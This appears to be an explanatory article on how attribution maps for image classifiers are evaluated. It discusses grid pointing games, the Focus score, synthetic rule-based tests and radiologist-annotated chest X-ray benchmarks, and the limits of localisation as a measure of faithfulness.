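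The game measures mass share with a tile as the annotated region and, despite its name, doesn't use the peak of the map. A uniform map scores 1/n² on an n × n grid, which is 0.25 for four tiles and 0.11 for nine. A blob in the centre of the grid also averages 1/n² over the tiles, so the game removes the advantage that central maps have on ordinary photographs.

It also does not assume that a classifier uses only the object. If the network recognises a cow by the grass, attribution to the grass still counts as correct because the grass is in the cow's tile. However, the score does not depend on where in the tile the attribution lies, so a map with all its attribution on an irrelevant corner of the right tile scores 1.

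The 2021 paper used grids of nine photographs, drawn from the 500 or 250 in each dataset that the network classified most confidently. If the network can't classify a photograph shown alone, there is no reason to expect attribution in that photograph's tile.

### Evidence in the wrong tile

Even when a model classifies the images confidently, the other tiles in a grid may affect the score for a class. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) shows a grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners. The second dog shares features with the first and affects the score for the first dog's breed, so a map that highlights both dogs may be right.

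The confidence filter fails here because a photograph can be classified confidently and still add to the score for another class. Suppose a photograph of either breed adds 20 to the score for its own breed and 12 to the score for the other. On its own, it gets a softmax probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁸) = 0.9997 for the correct breed. In a grid with both dogs and two unrelated photographs that add nothing, a perfectly faithful map for one breed puts 20/32 of its attribution in the right tile, for a score of 0.63.

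Rao and colleagues addressed this by changing the network. Their test, DiFull, passes each tile through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own classification head, the part that turns features into class scores. The head for the top-left tile has no connection to the other three tiles, so attributing its output to them is certainly wrong. Blanking out a tile doesn't guarantee this, because the network can still respond to the shape and position of the blank patch.

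A grid can also have two photographs of the same class, in the top-left and bottom-right corners. A method that highlights everything resembling the class will mark both, although only one can affect the score.

In their 2022 tests, Rao and colleagues used VGG11 and ResNet18, with grids of four photographs classified with at least 0.99 confidence and 2,000 maps per method for each test. They computed every method's maps at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer, because Grad-CAM normally explains only the end of a network, while gradient maps explain all of it.

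| Method | Grid pointing game | Disconnected heads |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, input × gradient | near chance at the input, good at the last layer | near perfect at every layer |
| Grad-CAM and most of its relatives | good only near the last layer | worse at the last layer, with attribution on both copies of the class |
| Occlusion | better at later layers | good, slightly worse at later layers |
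| RISE | poor | poor |

RISE fails because it gives attribution even to pixels with no influence, as in the earlier mass share comparison. Grad-CAM fails because it averages gradients across positions and applies the nonzero average everywhere, including in the disconnected tiles, where the gradient is zero. Layer-CAM avoids this error because it keeps a separate gradient for each position.

This failure depends on the altered network. An ordinary ResNet averages its last convolutional layer over all positions and then applies a linear layer, so the gradient is the same at every position and averaging it loses nothing. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, its map shows exactly what each position in that layer contributes to the score, apart from a constant. Input × gradient, summed over channels, gives the same map at that layer, which helps explain why the two methods score similarly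 in the grid game. The disconnected heads expose a defect in Grad-CAM's formula that could matter in a network that reads only a fixed part of the image, but they don't show that Grad-CAM misplaces attribution at the last layer of an unmodified ResNet.

The near-perfect scores also need careful interpretation, because the gradient is zero where there is no connection, so a gradient map passes however noisy it is inside the right tile. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), the extended version of the study, calls DiFull a coarse sanity check that a good method must pass but a bad one may pass too.

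They also tried a milder alteration, DiPart, which keeps the separate heads but lets the convolutional layers process the whole grid. Features near a tile's border can therefore include a little information from neighbouring tiles. The scores were similar, so the results don't depend on removing every connection between tiles.

### Noise, smoothing and settings

A map can contain information about the class and still score near chance at the input. Suppose every pixel has the value +1 or −1, with 55 per cent positive in the correct tile and 45 per cent positive in the other three. The grid score, which counts only positive values, is 55/(55 + 3 × 45) = 0.29, barely above the chance level of 0.25. Averaging each tile first gives the correct tile a mean of +0.1 and the others −0.1, which raises the score to 1.

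Blurring has much the same effect on real maps. On VGG networks, Rao and colleagues found that integrated gradients at the input, blurred with a 257-pixel kernel, outscored Grad-CAM at the last layer. The blur's standard deviation was about 64 pixels, more than a quarter of a tile's width, so the improvement is in identifying which photograph matters, not which part of it. On VGG19, blurring also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' scores from 0.3 to 0.78, so they then did well and badly on much the same grids.

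Blurring input × gradient attributions didn't help on networks with batch normalisation, which recentres the values between layers. Rao and colleagues suggest that recentring scrambles the signs of the individual contributions, and adding batch normalisation to a VGG network did remove the benefit of blurring.

The extended study covers seven convolutional networks and adds layer-wise relevance propagation, which scored best overall. Its success depended on a parameter, γ, that gives extra weight to positive contributions. Values up to 0.01 localised poorly, particularly at the input, while larger values did well throughout. Some versions of the method can also give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. Rao and colleagues show that rewriting a network can give high attribution to pixels that have no influence on the score. A good result for this method therefore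 applies only to the rules and the form of the network that were tested.

### The Focus score

In *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021) use a mosaic of four photographs, two from the class to explain and two from other classes. The Focus score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the two target photographs, so the chance level is 0.5. They argue that mosaics disturb a network less than deleting pixels does, because each photograph stays intact and only the borders are unfamiliar.

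With Grad-CAM, the score averaged 0.94 for a VGG16 trained to tell dogs from cats and 0.49 for one with random weights. Randomising only the top layer lowered the average to about 0.5. Scores tended to be higher when the two target photographs were next to each other, partly because attribution that spilled over a border could still land on a target. The later experiments therefore place the photographs at random.

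On 10,000 ImageNet mosaics, the mean scores were:

| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Arias-Duart and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients and SmoothGrad are close to random. This conclusion is too strong for integrated gradients, because they computed its maps at the input, where noise can hide a real difference between tiles, but computed Grad-CAM's maps at the last layer. In Rao and colleagues' tests, integrated gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM when both were computed at the last layer.

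The same paper also uses low scores to find faults in the classifier. For each pair of classes with a low average score, a person looks at the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring mosaics. One peacock mosaic scored 0.82 and another 0.49, and in the second the Grad-CAM map highlighted the round patch on an iguana's jowl, which resembles the eye-spots on a peacock's feathers. This finding is plausible and useful, but it assumes that the map is right and the classifier is at fault. When Arias-Duart and colleagues rank attribution methods, they count the same kind of error against the map, and the score alone can't be used to determine which interpretation is correct.

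### Testing the score for reliability

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, borrowed two tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. Psychologists check whether different raters rank the same people alike. Here each mosaic takes the place of a rater, and its Focus scores rank eight attribution methods. Krippendorff's alpha measures the agreement:

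α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

It is 1 when all the mosaics give the same ranking and about 0 when the rankings are random.

| Classes in the mosaics | ResNet50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Tabby cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Bernese and Greater Swiss mountain dogs | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| All ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |

For ResNet50, the ranking is fairly stable across mosaics when the classes look different, but close to arbitrary when they look alike. Even a ranking that is stable across mosaics can change with the network. LIME had the highest mean Focus score on ResNet50's ImageNet mosaics but only the fifth highest on VGG11's.

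The second test checked whether attribution methods agree on which mosaics are hard. For cats and cars on ResNet50, the rank correlations between methods were all below 0.6 and mostly near zero, but for the two dog breeds some were close to 1. A low score on a mosaic is therefore weak evidence that the mosaic is hard, unless several methods score low on it.

Fresz and colleagues also extended the score to negative attribution, which should fall on the photographs of other classes. Two of the added measures are

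sensitivity = positive attribution on the targets / all attribution on the targets,

specificity = negative attribution on the others / all attribution on the others,

with every amount taken as a size without its sign. Four of the methods produce negative values, and for these the alpha of sensitivity was usually higher than that of the Focus score. Fresz and colleagues count this as a benefit of the new measures.

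The dog mosaics, whose two classes were chosen to be hard to separate, suggest otherwise. On ResNet50, alpha was 0.98 for sensitivity and 0.24 for the Focus score. A map with no negative values has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0 on every mosaic, wherever its attribution lies. B-cos networks, which are built to produce their own attribution maps, come close to this because their maps are almost entirely positive. Sensitivity can thus rank methods very consistently by how much negative attribution they produce, which has little to do with whether their attribution falls on the right photograph.

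Fresz and colleagues say that reliability doesn't establish validity. They note that a map that highlights only one pixel, on a target photograph, gets a perfect score, the same flaw as in ordinary mass share. None of the methods did well on all the measures.

### Networks trained to follow a rule

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, control what the network learns. Their images are 64 pixels wide and show up to three white objects at random places on a black background: a letter A or B, a 10 by 10 box and a 4 by 4 box. The label follows one of seven rules. Two are simple and depend on one object, such as whether the large box is present. The other five involve several objects. Under one of these, if the large box is present, the label depends on whether the small box is too; otherwise it depends on the letter.

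A network was trained on each rule, and its answers were checked separately for every combination of objects. Some combinations differ in only one object, so accurate answers show which objects determine the label. Accuracy on the test images was at least 90 per cent for every combination and usually close to 100.

Each map then gets two scores, the mass share on the relevant objects and the mass share on the irrelevant ones. A relevant share above 0.5 counts as a success, and a larger share on the irrelevant objects counts as a failure.

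Under the simple rules, most of the fifteen variants of attribution methods averaged above 0.5, but the gradient map, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. Adding irrelevant objects lowered the relevant share even though the rule stayed the same. Every method did worse under the complex rules, and a method succeeded on all the combinations tested for a rule only once. On images with the large box and the letter B, most methods put more attribution on the letter than on the box, although only the box should count.

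#### What IoU missed

Kim and colleagues also computed IoU by highlighting the highest-valued pixels, using the same number of pixels as the relevant object contains. In their worked example, the relevant object has 247 pixels with a value of 1, the irrelevant object's pixels have a value of 0.8, and the background pixels have a value of 0.001. The highlight covers exactly the relevant object, so the IoU is 1 for that object and 0 for the irrelevant one. Their mass shares are 0.75 and 0.24, respectively.

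The published shares imply that the irrelevant object has about 100 pixels. Raising their value to 0.99 increases the object's mass share to 0.28 but leaves both IoUs unchanged. At 1.01, these pixels enter the highlight first and leave room for only 147 of the relevant object's pixels. The relevant object's IoU drops from 1 to 0.42, and the irrelevant object's rises from 0 to 0.40. IoU therefore misses a steady shift of attribution until the two objects change rank, when the shift looks like a sudden failure.

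IoU had the same limitation in the experiments. As the number of objects in the image increased, the share of attribution mass on relevant objects fell and the share on irrelevant objects rose, but IoU hardly changed for either group. Under the complex rules, IoU did fall for the relevant objects but stayed low for the irrelevant ones, so it showed that the maps had got worse but not where the attribution had gone.

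### What a known answer costs

These tests remove much of the guesswork about what the network used, but Kim and colleagues' checks only establish which objects change the label, while an attribution map usually explains a score. If the letter B moves the score from −8 to −6, the label stays the same, yet a map that gives the letter some credit still reflects a real influence. The disconnected heads avoid this problem because a tile without connections can't change the score at all, but they require testing a network that nobody would otherwise use.

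Mosaics require no change to the network, but it can misclassify them. When Fresz and colleagues ran ResNet50 on the cat and car mosaics, its top prediction was "tabby" for 27 per cent, "sports car" for 17.5 per cent and another class for the rest. Some of those other predictions were probably related classes, since each correct label was in the top five about three-quarters of the time. On the ImageNet mosaics, the class with two photographs was the top prediction 63 per cent of the time for ResNet50 and 35 per cent for VGG11. A low Focus score may therefore be partly due to the network classifying an unfamiliar layout poorly.

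Simple images can also inflate a method's score. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the relevant mass share fell for both simple and complex rules. On the least favourable combination of objects, every method scored far below 0.5, even with a simple rule. They regard scores on the black images as a rough upper limit on what to expect in practice. That seems reasonable for methods that fail on those images, but a method that succeeds still needs testing on ordinary photographs, where the correct attribution is unknown.

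### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Rao and colleagues left vision transformers for later work. DiPart suits them poorly because it relies on each convolutional feature depending on only a limited neighbourhood, whereas attention can combine patches from opposite corners of the grid as early as the first layer. Passing the tiles through the transformer separately would still disconnect them completely.

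*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies the ordinary grid game to twelve attribution methods on five networks, including the transformer ViT-B/16, with 100 grids of four photographs per method. It adds a "certified" version of the score, for maps whose important pixels provably stay the same under small changes to the image. The grids are 448 pixels wide, so each contains 784 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, four times as many as a normal 224-pixel input. A standard ViT-B/16 can process such a grid only if the software stretches its position codes or shrinks the image, and either step takes the network further from the conditions it was trained for.

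*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes grid-like patterns in transformer attribution maps that are caused by how these networks divide the image and route attention, and that change little between inputs. These patterns can also lower the grid score. If one held half the positive attribution and covered four tiles evenly, the score would be at most 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, reached when the other half is all in the correct tile.

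Some recent work uses grids only for convolutional networks. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) reports grid scores for ResNet-50 and VGG16, on up to 500 grids each. For the transformers ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B/16, it instead reports pointing game and mass share scores against object masks on up to 247 photographs, so these scores again depend on human annotation.

*DCBM* (2024) extends the game to classifiers built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. These classifiers first detect visual concepts and then use them to choose a class. The test puts a photograph in a grid with three others, takes its five strongest concepts, and measures how much of each concept's Grad-CAM map falls on the original photograph. The chance level is 0.25, which the paper calls the lower bound, although a map confined to the other three tiles would score 0. Such a map could even be correct. The photographs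 come from different classes, but they can still share concepts such as grass or wheels, and a faithful map should highlight a concept in every tile where it appears.

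## What scores against human annotations show

On an ordinary photograph or X-ray, nobody knows in advance which pixels the classifier used. A low localisation score can then mean any of the following:

- The map is wrong. The classifier uses the object, but the attribution method highlights something else.
- The classifier relies on something outside the annotated region, and the map shows this correctly.
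- The annotation doesn't fit the evidence. It may be so loose that it includes pixels the classifier has no reason to use, or so tight that it leaves out pixels that matter.

In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) argue that the problem arises because a faithful map depends on the image, the class and the model, while the annotated region depends only on the image and the class. If a researcher swaps the classifier for one that works in a completely different way, the annotated region stays the same.

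A high score is ambiguous too, even when the annotation fits the object well:

| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier uses the object | high score | high or low score |
| Classifier uses the background | low score | high or low score |

An unfaithful map scores high if it tends to highlight objects regardless of what the classifier does. For example, a blob in the centre of the picture often covers the object.

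### A classifier that recognises boats by water

*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) compares a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on the VOC07 photographs. Fisher vectors are an older technique that summarises the statistics of small patches across the picture. The Fisher classifier relied heavily on water to recognise boats and on sky to recognise aeroplanes. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) adds that the boat itself could get negative relevance because it hid some of the water.

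Suppose an annotator outlines such a boat exactly. A faithful map has all its positive attribution on the water, so its pixel precision, IoU and mass share are 0 and its peak counts as a miss. A map that fills in the boat gets a perfect score on all four, although it marks the pixels that lowered the class score. Taking absolute values or using a loose bounding box, which usually contains some water, would raise the faithful map's score above 0.

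Both works use the mismatch to study the classifier instead of the map. They divide the average positive relevance of pixels outside the box by the average inside it. For example, if every pixel has positive relevance and a box covering a quarter of the image has a mass share of 0.5, the ratio is (0.5/0.75)/(0.5/0.25) = 1/3. For aeroplanes, the ratio was particularly high with the Fisher classifier and among the lowest with the neural network, on the same photographs and boxes. The ratio contains much the same information as mass share. Both works attribute a poor value to the classifier, whereas attribution benchmarks attribute it to the map, and the number alone is not enough to support either conclusion.

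*MedicalPatchNet* gives a medical version of the argument. In an imaginary dataset, every X-ray with a fracture has an "R" marker and every other X-ray has an "L", and the classifier uses only the marker. A method that highlights bones at random will sometimes find a fracture, so it scores higher against the fracture annotations than a method that highlights the marker, which never finds one.

Real datasets have milder forms of this problem. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) discusses a brain scan dataset in which earlier work could predict tumour type from parts of the image outside the tumour. Training a network to keep its attribution on the lesion can raise its pointing score and mass share, but the network may still use cues outside the lesion. The same caution applies to the mass-share scores of the networks that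 Rao and colleagues trained, but not to their accuracy test on birds.

### Plausibility as a goal

Wang and Wang object that these metrics check a map against prior knowledge that is independent of the model. A classifier may rely on textures, or on accidental patterns in its training data, that no annotator would mark. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, cites several papers that warn against confusing a convincing explanation with a correct one. According to one, checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests the accuracy of the model, not the faithfulness of the explanation.

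Some researchers even argue that plausibility is a harmful goal. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that people who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it is right. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when faithfulness has legal consequences. If a hospital chooses the attribution method with the highest localisation score, it may be choosing the one most likely to highlight the lung even when the classifier is relying on a chest drain, which would hide the errors the hospital wants to find.

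Papers classify these metrics differently. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) places localisation under plausibility. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists the pointing game and IoU as measures of fidelity, alongside tests that delete pixels and record the change in the output. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) treats faithfulness and localisation as separate dimensions. This seems the safer choice, because overlap with a mask measures fidelity only if the model used what is inside the mask.

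### When the comparison is fair

Rendered scenes, mosaics and networks with disconnected parts can provide independent evidence that the model used the annotated region. On ordinary images, the covering test for near misses can do the same. If changing the background barely changes the class score, a map that puts most of its attribution on the background is probably wrong. Mass share suits this comparison better than IoU because it doesn't require the map to cover the whole region.

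Comparing several methods on the same classifier and images removes some of the ambiguity, because any gap in the scores must then come from the maps rather than from the classifier or the annotations. But the gap doesn't show which map is more faithful, and for the boat classifier the less faithful map would score higher.

Localisation is also a fair test when the aim is to agree with experts. Software meant to direct a radiologist to a nodule has failed if it points elsewhere, whatever evidence its classifier used. Localisation also suits weakly supervised segmentation, which turns attribution maps into object outlines. In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, Somani and Prasad give the example of a map that strongly highlights an aeroplane's wings but neglects its body, and so outlines it poorly. On VOC photographs, Grad-CAM maps covered only 50 to 60 per cent of the object on average, judged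 against masks from the segmentation model SAM2. Somani and Prasad therefore use the maps only as hints for SAM2, which fills in the rest of the object.

### Radiologists as a yardstick

A localisation score of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing what an expert would score. The researchers who released CheXlocalize measured expert performance on ten chest X-ray findings. Two radiologists outlined the findings on a test set of 668 X-rays, and three others independently outlined the same findings and marked the single most representative point of each. The second group's agreement with the first is the human benchmark. The researchers tested seven attribution methods in the same way: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, integrated gradients, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. The metrics were IoU after an automatic threshold and the hit rate, which is the pointing game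 without a margin.

Grad-CAM with the DenseNet121 network generally did best, but on average its IoU was 24 per cent below the radiologists' and its hit rate 29 per cent below. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76 per cent for IoU and 66 per cent for hit rate. The classifier detected support devices such as pacemakers and tubes very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, yet Grad-CAM's IoU for them was 0.163 and its hit rate 0.355.

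The human scores also show how uncertain the target is. The radiologists' highest average IoU for any finding was 0.72, for an enlarged heart. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, their hit rate was only 0.51, so about half the points they chose lay outside the reference outline. Grad-CAM's IoU on consolidation was 128 per cent higher than theirs, which probably reflects the difficulty of outlining consolidation more than the quality of the maps.

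Grad-CAM's IoU depended heavily on the size and shape of the finding. It rose by about 0.57 from the smallest example of a finding to the largest, fell by 0.43 from the least elongated to the most, and fell by 0.26 from the most rectangular to the least. The researchers blame Grad-CAM's coarse grid, which they describe as 14 by 14 cells stretched over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide. Each cell therefore spans about 140 pixels, which is far too wide to trace a catheter. Part of the size effect is unrelated to attribution, however, because highlighting the whole image also gives a higher IoU when the finding is larger.

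IoU rose with the classifier's confidence for every finding, and the rank correlation across all findings was 0.285. Some of this correlation arises because the researchers blanked a map whenever the predicted probability fell below a cut-off, so a finding that the classifier missed had both low confidence and an IoU of 0. On X-rays where the finding was present, the hit rate rose with confidence for only four of the ten findings.

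The researchers could not say whether the classifier or the maps were at fault. They worried most that a hospital might reject a sound classifier because of a bad map.

### A map that is exact by design

The network in *MedicalPatchNet*, published in February 2026, removes much of the doubt about the map. It divides a 512 by 512 X-ray into 64 square patches, scores each patch separately and averages the scores. The patch scores form the map, so the map shows exactly how much each patch contributed. On the ten CheXlocalize findings, the network classifies about as well as an ordinary EfficientNetV2-S that sees the whole image (area under the ROC curve of 0.907 against 0.908).

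| Map | Hit rate | IoU, true positives only | IoU, with false positives and false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedicalPatchNet, raw | 0.485 | 0.164 | 0.056 |
| MedicalPatchNet, scaled | 0.471 | 0.168 | 0.069 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.376 | 0.227 | 0.052 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.325 | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.303 | 0.215 | 0.049 |
| Radiologists | 0.814 | – | – |

The exact map still misses the finding about half the time. Some of the misses are due to coarseness, since each patch is an eighth of the image wide and the smoother maps average the scores over shifted copies of the X-ray. The rest must come from the classifier's use of other areas or from the annotations. *MedicalPatchNet* gives examples of both. In one false diagnosis of pneumothorax, its own map and the three others all highlighted the chest tube. For an enlarged heart, radiologists often outline the whole organ, whereas a classifier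 may need only its edges.

Among true positives, Grad-CAM++ has the best IoU and MedicalPatchNet the worst. The order reverses when the average includes false positives and false negatives, which always have an IoU of 0. Dividing the last column by the one before it suggests that true positives make up about 41 per cent of the cases for the scaled maps and 23 per cent for Grad-CAM. MedicalPatchNet therefore leads because it more often highlights something in the right X-rays, not because it outlines the findings better.

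The raw maps' hit rate beats Grad-CAM's by 0.109 on average, but most of that lead comes from lung lesions and pneumothorax, the two findings with the widest confidence intervals. Without those findings, the raw maps lead by 0.019 and the scaled maps by 0.073. Grad-CAM was also applied to a different network, so the comparison can't show whether a lead comes from better maps or from a classifier that uses different parts of the image.

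### Accurate classifiers with almost no overlap

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, found much larger mismatches between accuracy and overlap. They tested three chest X-ray classifiers with the gradient map, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a method of their own. Their method compresses the X-ray into a short code, shifts the code to raise or lower the prediction, and marks the pixels that change when it rebuilds the image. Each map highlighted as many pixels as the annotation contained. For the classifier trained on the most data, the results were:

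| Finding | Area under the ROC curve | IoU, lowest to highest of the four methods |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.90 | 0.27–0.35 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.87 | 0.11–0.16 |
| Lung opacity | 0.84 | 0.17–0.21 |
| Mass | 0.82 | 0.13–0.19 |
| Atelectasis | 0.78 | 0.05–0.11 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.78 | 0.01–0.03 |

Cohen and colleagues offer three explanations for the low pneumothorax scores: the classifier uses spurious features, the annotations are wrong, or the classifier responds to another disease that often occurs with pneumothorax. They conclude that the scores cast doubt on the use of masks to evaluate attribution.

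Chance levels would help in interpreting these scores. If an annotation covers a fraction a of the image, a randomly placed highlight of the same size has an IoU of about a/(2 − a). That is 0.01 for a finding that covers 2 per cent of the X-ray and 0.18 for one that covers 30 per cent. An IoU of 0.01 for pneumothorax could therefore be close to chance, and the much higher scores for enlarged hearts partly reflect the size of the heart.

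Two radiologists also viewed 240 predictions, half of them false positives, and rated whether the classifier was looking at the correct feature. For true positives, their ratings tended to rise with IoU. Cohen and colleagues take the study as a sign that the classifiers generally use the right features despite the low overlap. But the radiologists could judge only from the maps and animations, so their ratings measure plausibility too. One radiologist was sure the classifier sometimes predicted pneumothorax just because of a chest tube. Cohen and colleagues think this is likely because images of 224 by 224 pixels are too coarse to show the fine edge of a collapsed lung.

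### Whether well-placed maps help people

A map might also help someone decide when to trust a classifier. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested this with 320 lay users and 11 machine-learning experts. Users saw a photograph with the label and confidence from a ResNet-34, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a Grad-CAM map or an extremal perturbation map. Others saw the three most similar training images of the predicted class, or a map from a salient-object detector that did not use the classifier.

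On natural ImageNet photographs, an automatic rule that accepted labels above a fixed confidence was right 80.8 per cent of the time. Users who saw only the confidence were right 84.8 per cent of the time, and the best group with attribution maps reached 88.8 per cent. On photographs of 120 dog breeds, the automatic rule was right 81.1 per cent of the time, and users with attribution maps did worse. Only users who were shown similar training images beat the rule, at 82.9 per cent.

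Nguyen and colleagues then scored the maps of 150 correctly classified photographs from each dataset against bounding boxes. They used the pointing game with a 15-pixel tolerance, IoU at the best threshold for each method, and weakly supervised localisation, the box test with a required IoU of 0.5. The correlations with users' accuracy were:

| Maps | IoU | Weakly supervised localisation | Pointing game |
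|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM, dogs | −0.12 to 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.07 |
| Extremal perturbations, both datasets | −0.12 to 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.07 |

Even the highest correlation, 0.22, accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy. The design may understate the link, because as few as two users saw each image with a given map, which makes the accuracy figures noisy. Every label in this part of the study was also correct, so the correlations can't show whether well-placed maps help users catch mistakes, which is where they would be most useful. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the maps often highlighted the main object whether or not the label was right, which is a reason to doubt that they help. Over all the ImageNet trials, including wrong labels and deliberately altered images, users were right 72.1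 per cent of the time with the salient-object map and 72.6 per cent with Grad-CAM, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, found a more encouraging result for mass share. They showed 166 graduates in information technology maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME, and asked them to estimate how accurately a ResNet50 classified each of 12 classes. A 0.1 higher mass share was associated with an estimation error about 1.4 percentage points smaller within the Grad-CAM group and about 1.8 points smaller within the guided backpropagation group. The LIME group showed no significant link.

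Across the groups, though, the order was reversed. Grad-CAM had the lowest mass share (0.39, against 0.41 for LIME and 0.44 for guided backpropagation), but its users made the smallest errors, averaging 18 points against 20 to 21. The links within groups also rest on only 12 classes. The analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between classes, so a few classes that were both easy to judge and easy to localise could have produced these links.

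### Agreement with other scores

Localisation metrics can rank the same attribution methods differently. Somani and Prasad report IoU and a separate localisation accuracy for nine attribution methods on one network. The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.87 on VOC photographs, 0.69 on birds and 0.09 on underwater scenes. On the underwater scenes, KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works on patches, has the lowest IoU of the nine (0.29) but the second-highest localisation accuracy (0.90).

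Whether localisation scores agree with faithfulness tests depends on the test. Kares and colleagues found that guided backpropagation had the highest mass share and also did best when they deleted pixels in order of attribution. Grad-CAM had the lowest mass share but did best when they inserted pixels. *ODExAI*, which compared methods on object detectors, also ranked them differently on faithfulness than in the pointing game. Each study compared only three methods, which is too few for a meaningful correlation.

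Attribution maps of the same prediction can differ a good deal. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They attribute many of these differences to the methods' assumptions, for example about what replaces a missing pixel. Two maps can therefore differ because they measure different properties of the classifier, and a score against one annotated region does not account for this.

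Faithfulness tests are not a reliable standard for judging localisation metrics either. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that common faithfulness tests often rank methods differently, and that an absurdly wrong attribution called Fake-CAM can beat leading methods on them. When a map does well on localisation but poorly on a deletion test, either metric may be at fault.
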